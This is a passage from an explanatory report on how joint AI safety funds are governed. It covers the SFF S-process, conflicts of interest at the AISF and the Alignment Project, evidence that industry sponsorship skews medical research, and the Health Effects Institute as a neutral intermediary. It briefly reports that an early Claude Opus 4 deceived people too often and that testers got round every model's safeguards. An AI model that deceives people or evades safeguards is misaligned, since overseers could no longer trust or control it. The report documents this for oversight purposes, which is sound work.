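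The evaluators also work within Tallinn's published priorities. Liron Shapira, an evaluator in the 2026 round, told potential applicants that "it all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities" (Shapira 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). The most important of those priorities is reducing the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an evaluator cannot block a grant that another evaluator wants to make. The system is meant to favour projects that, in the fund's words, "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, even though at least two of the 12 evaluators publicly dissociated themselves from the recommendation. It also recommended $1.6m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and all but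 $46,000 of that came from the freedom evaluators.

To give some weight to broader agreement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created an artificial extra evaluator whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the other evaluators' curves (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). This evaluator directed $1.7m in the 2024 round and $3.6m in 2025, about a tenth of the 2025 total. FAR.AI, which also received an AISF grant, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, probably because many evaluators liked it moderately.

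Before the discussions start, evaluators declare their links with applicants, and the group votes on how to handle each one. An evaluator with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but cannot otherwise join the discussion or give the applicant money. If Asha were on the training course's board, she would have to put her £2m elsewhere. The course would still receive nearly £1.2m, all of it from Ben, instead of £1.5m.

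These rules protect against an evaluator favouring a friend's organisation, but outsiders cannot easily check whether evaluators follow them. Three of the 12 evaluators in 2025 chose to remain anonymous. The rules also do not apply to the funder, Tallinn, who was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Where the S-process is weak

The most serious weakness is that evaluators have too little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been an SFF evaluator four times, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications, even after a first filter had removed those that nobody endorsed. SFF requires evaluators only to skim each application and expects them to spend about 30 hours on a round, which is about nine minutes per application before any meetings. Mowshowitz spent much longer and still found that the process was "clearly breaking down".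 In an earlier guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he warned readers that he had relied heavily on rules of thumb.

Another group influences which applications the evaluators consider. An application normally needs a "speculation grant", a small early payment that any member of this trusted group can approve. Survival and Flourishing Fund says that Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the members. In past rounds, over 95 per cent of the applications that evaluators considered had such a grant. An evaluator can add an application that lacks one, but rarely does.

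The curves also reward applicants for asking for more. Suppose the testing lab persuades Asha that it could use £4m instead of £2m. She values the first pound the same as before, but the value of each further pound now falls half as fast. She therefore gives the lab her whole £2m, which is £500,000 more than it would have received. An evaluator who knows this can correct for it by drawing a steeper curve, but has to guess how much of the plan is real.

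Evaluators also have a small incentive to be dishonest. If Asha understates her interest in the course and moves £100,000 from it to the lab, Ben's share shifts towards the course and makes up £25,000 of the loss. By her true curves, this leaves her slightly better off. The incentive is stronger when evaluators spend their own money, because each can hope another will pay for a project they both like.

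SFF's recent rounds have had one funder, so they are a way for Tallinn to delegate his giving rather than a pooled fund. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka's organisation launched in 2026, uses SFF's method for many donors at once. To address the problem of donors waiting for others to pay, it has those who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. If the foundation with £5m and the agency with £2m both wanted to fund a £700,000 project, the foundation would pay £500,000 and the agency £200,000. Mowshowitz thinks donors could still game the system to some extent, but that others would notice.

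Anyone giving at least $100,000 a year can join the platform, and donors can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves, or both. They pay a 5 per cent fee on top of their grants, of which 2 per cent goes to the evaluators. They commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so the platform is closer to aligned funding than to a single pot. Its organisers expected the first round to distribute about $20m, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has decided the grants. Evaluators do not have to look at every application, which should ease the time problem but may mean that nobody reads an unfamiliar project's application closely.

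### Where the two AI safety funds fit

Neither the AISF nor the Alignment Project has published a voting system for its funders. Since the Forum took over from Meridian, the AISF has most closely resembled the programme-lead model, with the Forum, an industry body, as the lead. The companies can influence the Forum as members. The four philanthropic partners are not members, so a foundation that disliked the Forum's choice of "urgent bottlenecks" could object or decline to give again, but it has no published right to block anything.

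The Alignment Project combines a programme lead with a shared list, since the funders chose from AISI's shortlist. A company could decline to pay for research on its own model, but it could not stop AISI or another funder from paying for it. Funders would not have known about outlines that AISI rejected at the first stage, including any they would have liked, unless AISI had shared the full list.

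| Design | Who can start a project | Who can block one | What a donor can do when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to money | Donors with enough combined votes | A large donor, or several small ones together | Seek allies, or stop paying |
| Equal votes | A majority of donors, however little they pay | Half of the donors or more | Seek allies, or pay less and give separately |
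| Blocs with a mutual veto | Majorities in both blocs | Either bloc | Persuade its own bloc to object |
| Board with an independent majority | The board or its staff | The board | Persuade the board, or stop paying |
| Programme lead | The lead | The lead | Press for a new lead, or stop paying |
| Separate choices from a shared list | Any donor, from the list | Whoever draws up the list | Fund something else |
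| S-process at SFF | Any evaluator with a budget | The funder; no single evaluator | The funder can change the amounts |
| S-process on Lightcone Commons | Any donor, or an evaluator whom a donor follows | Nobody, if a donor is willing to pay | Follow another evaluator, choose directly, or leave |
| AISF since 2025 | The Frontier Model Forum | The Frontier Model Forum | Object, or decline to give again |
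| Alignment Project | AISI's shortlist, then any funder | AISI at the first stage; afterwards each funder for its own money | Decline to fund the project |

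## How are conflicts of interest handled when companies fund research on their own products?

A conflict of interest exists when someone with influence over a decision stands to gain or lose from it. It can matter even if nobody behaves badly. A judge whose brother is the defendant might reach the same verdict as any other judge, but courts keep her off the case because nobody could be sure of that.

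Funds like the AISF and the Alignment Project face four conflicts:

| Conflict | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A company pays for tests of its own models | The four AI developers that set up the AISF | The fund avoids research that might embarrass them |
| An adviser has a link with an applicant | Yoshua Bengio and LawZero | The applicant gets an easier assessment |
| An adviser has a link with a funder | Zico Kolter and OpenAI | The advice favours the funder's interests |
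| A state body evaluates companies that help pay for its grants | AISI, which tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic | The evaluators go easy on a donor |

The right-hand column lists possibilities, and neither fund's public record shows that any of them happened. If an adviser has a link to an applicant, a fund can keep the adviser out of the discussion. A company's conflict is harder to handle, because its money is still in the fund even if its staff are kept out too.

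### The AISF's rules

The AISF's conflict-of-interest policy was a separate document on the fund's website. Three calls required applicants to meet the policy but did not explain what counted as a conflict, or whether an applicant who had one was excluded or only had to declare it.

The AI Safety Fund also described itself in the calls as "independent of its funders". It promised not to hold criticism of those funders against applicants, so a team that had publicly accused OpenAI of releasing a model too early could still apply.

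But the promise covered an applicant's opinions before the grant, and the calls made no such promise about findings afterwards. It also ruled out only disqualification. In a round where about one proposal in nine succeeded, a slightly lower score would have had the same effect, without the applicant ever knowing why. The criteria offered some indirect protection because reviewers gave credit for outside peer review and open release. A grantee who wanted to publish unfavorable findings could point to a plan the fund had already approved.

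Many of the specialists who test frontier models also work directly with the companies that make them. Apollo Research, which won an AISF grant, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and worked with OpenAI in 2025 on training models not to scheme. A strict rule against such ties would have excluded some of the most experienced applicants. Evaluators with these ties can still report unfavorable findings. After testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised against deploying it because it deceived people too often, and Anthropic published the advice in May 2025.

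### The Alignment Project's rules

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, when its research sponsors judged the short applications. This was sensible, since most rejections came at that stage. But AISI did not explain who had to declare a conflict, which links counted as conflicts, or what a reviewer with a conflict had to do.

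The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the project's backers, was a little more specific about its own grants. According to its description of how it selects projects (ARIA, 2024), it asked applicants about potential conflicts and required external reviewers to undergo conflict checks and sign confidentiality agreements.

The Alignment Project's firmest rule kept research sponsors off the final panel. This guards against bias from a sponsor's enthusiasm for a proposal, but not from a panel member's past work with the applicant.

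The UK AI Security Institute let companies score applications alongside the other funders, and no published rule required a company to recuse itself from proposals about its own models.

It is hard for outsiders to check how conflicts of interest were handled. When the UK AI Security Institute published the full list of successful projects in February 2026, it described the final assessors only as "expert reviewers and a moderation board", so outsiders cannot look for links between the winners and the people who chose them. The institute did not mention any reviewers standing aside because of a conflict.

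### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) named Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the grants, but the announcement did not mention that he was also one of the programme's seven advisers. AISI's page about the advisers describes him as a professor in Montreal and scientific director of Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and does not mention LawZero. Both roles were public, but readers had to combine information from the two pages to see that he held both.

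How much the link matters depends on what advisers did. According to the same page, their task is to guide the project's "direction and research focus". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also told applicants that advisers might be among the experts supporting funded projects. Neither role involves choosing grants, and AISI included sponsors, a panel and a selection board in its account of the selection process, but no advisers. However, AISI did not publish a rule barring advisers from reviewing applications.

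Bengio had other connections with the project's backers. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science for governments, and AISI hosts its secretariat. ARIA appointed him in 2024 as scientific director of a research programme on AI safety, and Schmidt Sciences was among LawZero's first donors. Such ties are fairly normal for one of the best-known scientists in a small field. A rule barring every organisation with a tie to any of the 16 backers would exclude many good applicants.

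The financial motive was also weak. LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30m, so a grant at the project's usual maximum of £1m would have added less than 5 per cent to that. LawZero would also have been a strong candidate in almost any competition for alignment funding.

The public record does not show whether Bengio saw any applications, whether anyone on the panel had worked with him, or how LawZero's proposal scored. Reviewers judged the team as well as the idea, so even if Bengio had recused himself completely, the AISI staff who read LawZero's application would have known that its founder was an adviser to their programme.

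### Zico Kolter and OpenAI

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the project's website lists only that position. He also joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee a month later. The committee can delay the release of models it considers unsafe. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, Kolter stayed on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and he can observe meetings of the company's own board.

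The order of events makes a simple exchange of favours unlikely. The government named Kolter as an adviser when it launched the project in July 2025, and OpenAI joined as a funder in February 2026. By then the research agenda was almost seven months old and AISI had planned to finish choosing projects by mid-November, so OpenAI's money came too late to influence the first round's topics or shortlist much.

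But the conflict existed before the grant. OpenAI has a large interest in which alignment research gets done, whether or not it pays for any, and its directors have a duty to the organisation. If Kolter advised on the research agenda, he already had that duty. He also had a good reason to be involved, since he is an expert on attacks against AI models and his job at OpenAI is to restrain the company when its models are dangerous.

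OpenAI gave an assurance that its money did not influence the selection process, but that process already let each funder use its own criteria. The assurance could therefore be true even if OpenAI picked the projects it liked best from those AISI had approved. Whether it did so is not public. It is also unclear whether Kolter helped bring OpenAI into the coalition. That would not have been improper, and persuading a rich company to pay for outside research might have been his most useful contribution to the project.

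AISI could have removed some of the doubt by listing Kolter's OpenAI post next to his university one. It does list another adviser, Sydney Levine, as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, which does not fund the project.

### The evaluator and its donors

AISI's main work is testing AI models. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon now help fund its grant programme, so AISI depends on some companies for both money and models.

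The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably depends more on companies' models than on their money. Companies give AISI early access, but British law does not require them to. AISI's recruitment notice on its project website offers staff "priority access to top models", which the companies could withdraw at any time. OpenAI's £5.6m supports researchers outside the institute, so if OpenAI withdrew it, AISI would have a smaller grant programme but could still do its tests.

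This suggests that the grants add only a little to a dependence that already existed. AISI has also published results that the companies would not have chosen for their advertising, including that its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. A reader cannot tell from published results what a more independent evaluator would have reported. (American health agencies have had their own trouble with gifts from the National Football League and the alcohol industry.)

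### Evidence that sponsors affect findings

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared studies funded by the maker of a drug or medical device with studies funded in other ways. Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical research.

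| Outcome | Company-funded compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

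If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. The company-funded studies did about as well on most standard checks of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got the drug. So a reader who checked only the methods would probably have missed the difference.

Some of the gap may exist because companies pay for large trials only when earlier evidence is promising, which would make their trials succeed more often even without bias. That explanation works less well when companies test their products against each other. In *Why olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of the company-funded comparisons, although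 the drugs couldn't all be better than each other. A sponsor could get this result even if every measurement was honest, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of the rival's.

The effect can be much larger when researchers have to interpret mixed evidence. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. Of the reviews whose authors had links with the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

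### How far the medical evidence transfers

In most of the ways they differ, a joint AI fund looks less prone to conflicts of interest than a drug trial. A drug company often designs the trial, holds the data and helps write the paper, while the AISF's grantees design and run their own studies. Several rival companies share the cost of a joint fund, so no single company is the sponsor. The Alignment Project also funds a lot of mathematics and economics, and a theorem about incentives doesn't make any company's product look good or bad.

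The direction of any bias is also harder to predict than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company might want a test to show that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, but it might also benefit from a reputation for building very powerful systems, or want a frightening result about a competitor. The most comparable evidence in the Cochrane review is on harms, because safety tests look for harm. This is also the review's weakest result, since it rests on only four papers and its confidence interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

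In other ways, AI testing is more exposed to conflicts of interest than medicine. Researchers register drug trials in advance, and regulators inspect the data. AI evaluators have fewer shared standards and more choices to make. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a team must decide how many attempts to give it, which tools it can use and how long to spend improving the instructions. A team that makes little effort will get weak results, which make the model look safe. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, and the paper may still look careful.

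Nobody seems to have compared company-funded and independent AI evaluations on the scale of the Cochrane review, but individual cases give reason for concern. Epoch AI, a research institute, released a difficult mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. Only in December, when OpenAI announced a high score on it, did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it did, but Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors.

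Selective reporting also happens without any grant. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that can try many versions and show only the best one will look better than it should. The ranking's organisers disputed parts of the paper.

### Four remedies

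Recusal removes few assessments in a fund of this size. Suppose eight panel members each read all 101 shortlisted applications, and each member has links with five applicants. If they all recuse themselves from those applications, the panel loses 40 of 808 assessments, or about 5 per cent. The loss is greater in a narrow subject, where the three people who understand a proposal may all have worked with the team behind it. A recusal rule also needs to define a link. A reasonable definition would include a job with the applicant in the past year, an expected job, a board seat, a financial stake and a close relative on the staff.

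Recusal does not work for setting the research agenda, which affects every applicant. If advisers had to leave a discussion about funding interpretability because their own groups work on it, nobody would be left to discuss it. For these decisions, the fund can only publish its advisers' interests and choose advisers whose interests differ.

**Publishing scores** would let outsiders check the outcome. If AISI published the panel's ranking of the 60 funded projects, few people would question LawZero's grant if it had come twelfth out of 101, but AISI would have to explain a rank of ninetieth. The fund need not name rejected applicants, since doing so might discourage people in other fields from applying. Scores are still weak evidence if the reviewers were partial, and they don't cover the roughly 700 applications that never reached the panel. Reviewers may also be tempted to score famous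 applicants generously if the scores will be published. Publishing recusals alongside the scores would help, and one sentence would be enough to state that an adviser played no part in selection.

A right to publish matters most when a company's own product is being tested. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the American regulator's files. The regulator judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, only three were published as the regulator saw them, 22 went unpublished, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, so even doctors who read every published article would have been misled.

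An AI safety fund could prevent this with a clause in the grant agreement. It might give funders 30 days to read a draft, correct errors and point out details that could help an attacker, with no power to stop the paper. Somebody independent would need to settle disputes over dangerous details, because a company that can decide alone what is too dangerous to publish has a veto. The Alignment Project, which left publication terms to each funder, has no such clause for all its grants. (An intermediary such as the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from car makers and the American government, can also hold the publishing decision itself.)

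**Model access on equal terms** would let other researchers correct a biased study after publication. Anyone can buy a rival's drug and run another trial, but an AI company can use its terms of service to limit what outsiders do with its model, or suspend the account of someone who attacks it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to punish researchers who test their models in good faith.

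Equal terms of access would mean the same models, usage limits and prices for every qualified team, whoever pays for its research and whatever it found last time. This is easier to arrange for deployed models, to which the AISF limited most of its grants. Companies choose who sees their unreleased models, and they have real security reasons to keep the number small. A fund could have someone else choose the testers and ask its corporate members to accept the list before they know which model will be tested or what the testers will find.

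## What does a neutral intermediary do, and how neutral can it be?

Funders are badly placed to apply rules on recusal and publication to themselves. An intermediary can do it for them, along with a lot of routine work. If the foundation, the company and the agency in the hypothetical £10m fund hired one, it would have eight tasks, nearly all of which involve both paperwork and judgement.

| Task | Clerical part | Part that needs judgement |
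|---|---|---|
| Receiving money | Opening an account, chasing late payments | Whether to accept a gift with conditions attached |
| Due diligence | Checking registration and accounts | Whether thin accounts should rule out a promising new group |
| Running the call | Operating the portal, answering routine questions | What the call asks for, which largely decides who applies |
| Recruiting reviewers | Scheduling, expenses, confidentiality forms | Whom to ask, and which links count as conflicts |
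| Contracting | Filling in a standard agreement | Terms on publication and ownership, and any exceptions |
| Paying | Making transfers | Whether a missed milestone is a reason to stop |
| Reporting | Collecting accounts and progress reports | How frankly to tell funders that a project is failing |
| Shielding grantees from funders | Passing on messages | Which requests from funders to refuse |

Of an administrator's tasks, recruiting reviewers probably matters most. Without breaking any rules, two administrators could use the same portal and criteria on the same 100 proposals and still fund quite different projects, because one recruited reviewers mainly from AI companies and the other mainly from universities.

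Shielding researchers from funders is the intermediary's hardest task to see from outside. Suppose the university team finds that the company's model can hide its abilities, and someone at the company wants to discuss the draft paper. If the company pays the team directly, that person calls a researcher who needs another grant next year. With an intermediary, she can pass the request on, and the intermediary can reply that every funder will get the paper on the same day. This works only if the intermediary can risk annoying the company.

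An administrator that handles only paperwork can be as neutral as a bank because it makes no decisions that a funder would want to influence, but it also gives grantees no protection.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, has done all the work of an intermediary since 1980. It funds research on the health effects of air pollution, especially from vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution, and car makers bear much of the cost of meeting the limits, so each has reason to distrust studies that the other paid for.

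In 2000, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) typically got half its funds from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). Its *HEI Sponsors* still calls the funding "balanced". With an equal split, the EPA can't easily dismiss a finding that favors the car makers as industry research, and the companies can't easily dismiss a finding that supports tighter rules as government research.

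The board is meant to be independent of both the EPA and the vehicle industry. The Health Effects Institute's *Board of Directors* lists Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon fired during the Watergate scandal, among its founding members. Today's members include university deans and a former chair of the American nuclear regulator, and none is listed as working for the EPA or a vehicle company. But the sponsors have some say in who joins. *HEI Update Summer 2020* (2020) reported that the board voted in two new members after the industry and EPA sponsors had approved them. If both sides must approve, neither can fill the board with its allies, but a candidate who had strongly criticised either one would probably struggle to join.

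Two committees of scientists do most of HEI's work. The Research Committee develops the calls for proposals, chooses studies and oversees them. The Review Committee judges the final reports and writes a commentary on each study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report. The committees are separate because people who chose a study have some interest in its looking like a good choice. AISI kept research sponsors off its final panel for a similar reason, but HEI separates these roles when judging findings as well as proposals.

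The commentaries can be blunt. In one HEI study, a team at the University of Texas at Austin exposed lung cells to polluted air to see how it affected their RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions. The Review Committee called the approach exciting but pointed out that the pollutant concentrations were much higher than in even heavily polluted cities and seemed to have poisoned the cells.

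The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from both committees. Sponsors can comment on a draft call for applications, but they cannot apply, review applications or take part in funding decisions. Outside experts review the applications, the Research Committee chooses among them, and the board approves the choice. The board usually accepts the committee's scientific judgement and mainly checks whether it followed the process.

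Under the policy, a reviewer has a conflict if, for example, she has worked with a leading member of the team in the past three years, comes from the same institution, or wrote a letter supporting the application. She must then leave the room and cannot score the proposal. If too many reviewers have to leave, HEI brings in outside consultants. Investigators must disclose any payment above $3,000 from the previous 36 months.

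HEI allows some exceptions, mostly where sponsors have knowledge that others lack. Sponsors' staff may join a laboratory visit or review a special report if they have the right expertise. They may also sit on a committee that advises on emerging technologies but does not choose or review studies.

The sponsors have most influence over the agenda. In 2000 HEI claimed "complete autonomy" in setting its priorities. But the federal record of the EPA's current grant, as copied by the commercial database HigherGov, refers to research needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors" in a five-year plan. Both descriptions could be accurate if the sponsors suggest topics and HEI decides among them. It would still be hard to get a subject into the plan if neither the EPA nor the car makers wanted to study it.

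### The Six Cities dispute

In 1993, Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues published a study of 8,111 adults in six American cities, followed for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In a larger study of 552,138 adults recruited by the American Cancer Society, the gap was 17 per cent. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set new national limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come mostly from burning fuel.

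The limits would be expensive to meet, and people in industry and Congress examined the studies closely. Some insisted that data collected with federal money should be public, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Critics also had scientific objections, including that the researchers might not have adequately accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution readings could not describe long-term exposure.

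Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team HEI would select. HEI's board appointed an expert panel under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions at the start, which presumably let critics have their objections tested. A special panel of the Review Committee then assessed the results.

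Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. They found a few errors, none of which made a material difference. The recalculated gap in death rates was 28 per cent instead of 26 in the Six Cities study, and 18 per cent instead of 17 in the other.

Then they tried to break the result. They added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as exercise and marital status, and built their own pollution dataset for the larger study. The link between fine particles and deaths survived, but some analyses weakened it:

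- It dropped substantially in the Six Cities data, though it stayed statistically significant, when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the study.
- It shrank in the larger study when they took account of the fact that neighbouring cities tend to resemble each other.
- It also shrank there when they included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, which had its own link with deaths.

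The results confirmed for the EPA that the original studies were sound, but also gave its critics evidence that fine particles might not be solely responsible. The review panel added that no single study of this kind could establish a cause. HEI published the original researchers' comments in the same volume.

The reanalysis dealt with the confidentiality problem by letting a trusted team see the data on everyone's behalf. It did not end the argument about open data. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recalls that the Six Cities study faced attacks as "secret science". In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule that could have stopped it from relying on studies whose data were not public. In comments to the agency in 2020, HEI objected that the best scientific reviews use the full range of studies, and warned that the rule would impose large costs on researchers.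 It had publicly criticised one of its two main funders, which carried on paying. (A federal court threw out the final version of the rule in 2021.)

A fund for AI safety could use the same method. If a company disputed a finding that its model could help with a biological attack, an intermediary could choose a team to repeat the tests and give it access to questions too dangerous to publish. Both sides would have to agree, since an intermediary modeled on HEI would have no power to demand anyone's data. The team would also need to work faster than Krewski's, which took from 1998 to 2000, because few AI models remain current for that long.

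### HEI's money since 2025

Funding for HEI's main air pollution programme has become less evenly split between the EPA and industry. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for the programme were $2.2m in the year to June 2025, down from $4.3m the year before. Industry paid about $5.3m in both years, so the EPA's share of this joint funding fell from 45 per cent to 30. The agency still provided more than half of HEI's total income, because it paid another $5.1m for separate research on energy.

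Timing may explain part of the fall. A new five-year EPA grant began in September 2025, so the previous one may have been running down. HigherGov lists the new grant at $15m, or $3m a year. If industry keeps paying at its present rate, the EPA will provide about 36 per cent of the joint money until 2030.

The EPA faced a much larger threat. The Trump administration proposed to cut the agency's 2026 budget by 54.4 per cent, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported in July that the EPA was closing its Office of Research and Development, one of the offices that HEI lists as sponsors. Less than two months later, HEI received its new grant from a different EPA office, the Office of Air and Radiation. HEI seems to have survived the closure with a smaller government contribution, but its next renewal will depend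 on an agency with far fewer scientists.

### What neutrality costs

HEI's accounts give an unusually clear picture of what an intermediary spends when it does the whole job.

| HEI's spending, year to June 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research studies in the main programme | $4.8m |
| Planning research and selecting studies | $0.8m |
| Managing studies | $0.3m |
| Reviewing studies | $0.4m |
| Publishing and communicating results | $2.1m |
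| Energy and global health projects | $5.3m |
| Administration | $1.9m |
| Total | $15.7m |

Administration took 12 per cent, but HEI's method also involves spending on selecting, managing and reviewing studies. After those costs and the main programme's share of administration, about 64 cents of each dollar went to the studies, before any spending on publication. At that ratio, £6.4m of the hypothetical £10m fund would reach researchers, compared with £9.2m if an administrator charged 8 per cent and did little besides paperwork.

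The comparison makes the cheaper administrator look better than it should, because if an intermediary doesn't pay people to read the proposals and check the results, volunteers or the funders' own staff have to do it. AISI's researchers read over 800 applications for the Alignment Project, and their salaries may not be included in its £27m total.

Published fees are rare in AI safety, and the 5 per cent that Lightcone Commons charges is one of the few.

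### The intermediaries in AI safety

Renaissance Philanthropy, an American nonprofit that the former White House science official Tom Kalil founded in 2024, has a narrow job in the Alignment Project. OpenAI wrote that it was "supporting the grant's administration", while Business Today (2026) described it as administering the grant. OpenAI also said that its money created no new selection process, so Renaissance's work is probably mostly clerical, receiving and paying out money. An American company giving $7.5m to a programme run by a British ministry might well want a nonprofit to handle the transfer.

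OpenAI's announcement does not mention a fee. A 5 per cent fee would be £280,000, close to the average cost of a project on Irving's estimate. OpenAI may have paid for the administration separately. Renaissance serves OpenAI while also funding the programme itself, but this matters little as long as it has no say over which projects OpenAI's money supports.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has a very different role, because its donors want its judgement. Its manager, JueYan Zhang, worked in hedge funds for a decade to earn money to give away. Schmidt Sciences' staff profile *JueYan Zhang* dates the fund's start to September 2023 and puts the total raised at more than $10m. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* gives newer figures of over $30m raised and more than 150 grants.

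AISTOF is a pooled fund that pays for technical research, audits and policy work. Donors who join accept the programme lead's choice of grants. He is neutral between them only in the sense that none of them has to approve each grant. He also belongs to the group that can approve speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he can help an organisation get money from two sources that look independent.

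AISTOF itself uses intermediaries. It has given $4.6m to 46 projects through Manifund since 2024, an average of $100,000 each. Its Manifund profile does not list a management fee.

Fiscal sponsors work on behalf of the people who receive the money. A small group of researchers is often not a legal entity, so it cannot sign a grant agreement or employ anyone. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that does both for it. For example, Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records a 2025 grant from Tallinn for a programme that organises newcomers into research teams. The grant went to a charity called Ashgro and consisted of $90,000 outright and a $110,000 matching pledge.

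American fiscal sponsors commonly charge between 5 and 10 per cent, or $10,000 to $20,000 on $200,000. Fees can add up when a gift passes through several organisations. If a multi-donor fund, a grant platform and a fiscal sponsor each took 5 per cent, the researchers would receive about $85,700 of a $100,000 donation. For a team of two, paying these fees may still be cheaper than setting up a charity.

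A sponsor is legally responsible for what its projects do with the money, so it has interests of its own. A charity with dozens of projects might hesitate to take on one that planned to attack a company's model in breach of its terms of service, even if the funder was willing to pay for it.

### Where neutrality runs out

A funder rarely has to pressure an intermediary, because it can decline to renew the contract. HEI has some protection against this because many companies sponsor it. It listed 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors in 2025, and if they supplied all the industry money, each paid about $276,000 on average, or 2 per cent of HEI's income. Losing one of them could do little damage. HEI is much more exposed to losing the EPA's support, and its unrestricted reserves were only $2.1m, enough for about seven weeks of spending.

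HEI's independence also depends on its two kinds of sponsor wanting different things. Four AI developers cannot balance each other in this way if they all dislike the same finding. In the AISF, the philanthropists could have balanced the companies, but whether Meridian could have run the fund without the companies' money depends on how much each funder paid, which is unknown. The closest equivalent to HEI would be a fund paid for half by developers and half by a government agency that regulates them.

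Sponsors can also gain influence when an administrator lacks the expertise to judge proposals and has to rely on others' judgement. The Meridian Institute, for example, planned to rely on the Forum's member companies. HEI has scientists on its staff, and all 11 people who served on its Research Committee in 2025 worked at universities, five of them outside the United States. Looking abroad is a sensible way to find experts without ties to the sponsors. Finding such experts would be harder for a fund that studies the newest AI models, since many of the people who know them best work for the companies that build them.

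The intermediary can also fail for reasons of its own, as Meridian did. HEI's unrestricted reserves grew slightly in the latest year, even though it ran a deficit of about $2.5m. The whole deficit came from money that donors had already earmarked, which HEI was presumably spending as they intended. Together with a $2.2m deficit the year before, this deficit cut HEI's net assets from $10.6m to $5.9m.

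Funders can check accounts like these before signing a contract and every year after that. They can also keep grant money in a separate account that the administrator's creditors cannot reach, and name a replacement administrator in advance. The contract should cover the files as well as the money, because a new administrator without the reviewers' scores would have to rerun the competition.

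## What happens when private money goes through a government research agency?

A government research agency already has staff to do the work that funders would otherwise pay an intermediary to do, and it usually adds public money. But donors accept public rules on who may apply and who chooses the recipients. They also take on political risk that they would mostly avoid with a private administrator.

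### How an agency can accept private money

A US government agency needs Congress's permission to keep a donor's gift and spend it on research. Otherwise, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials to hand the money to the Treasury, and only Congress can decide how it is spent.

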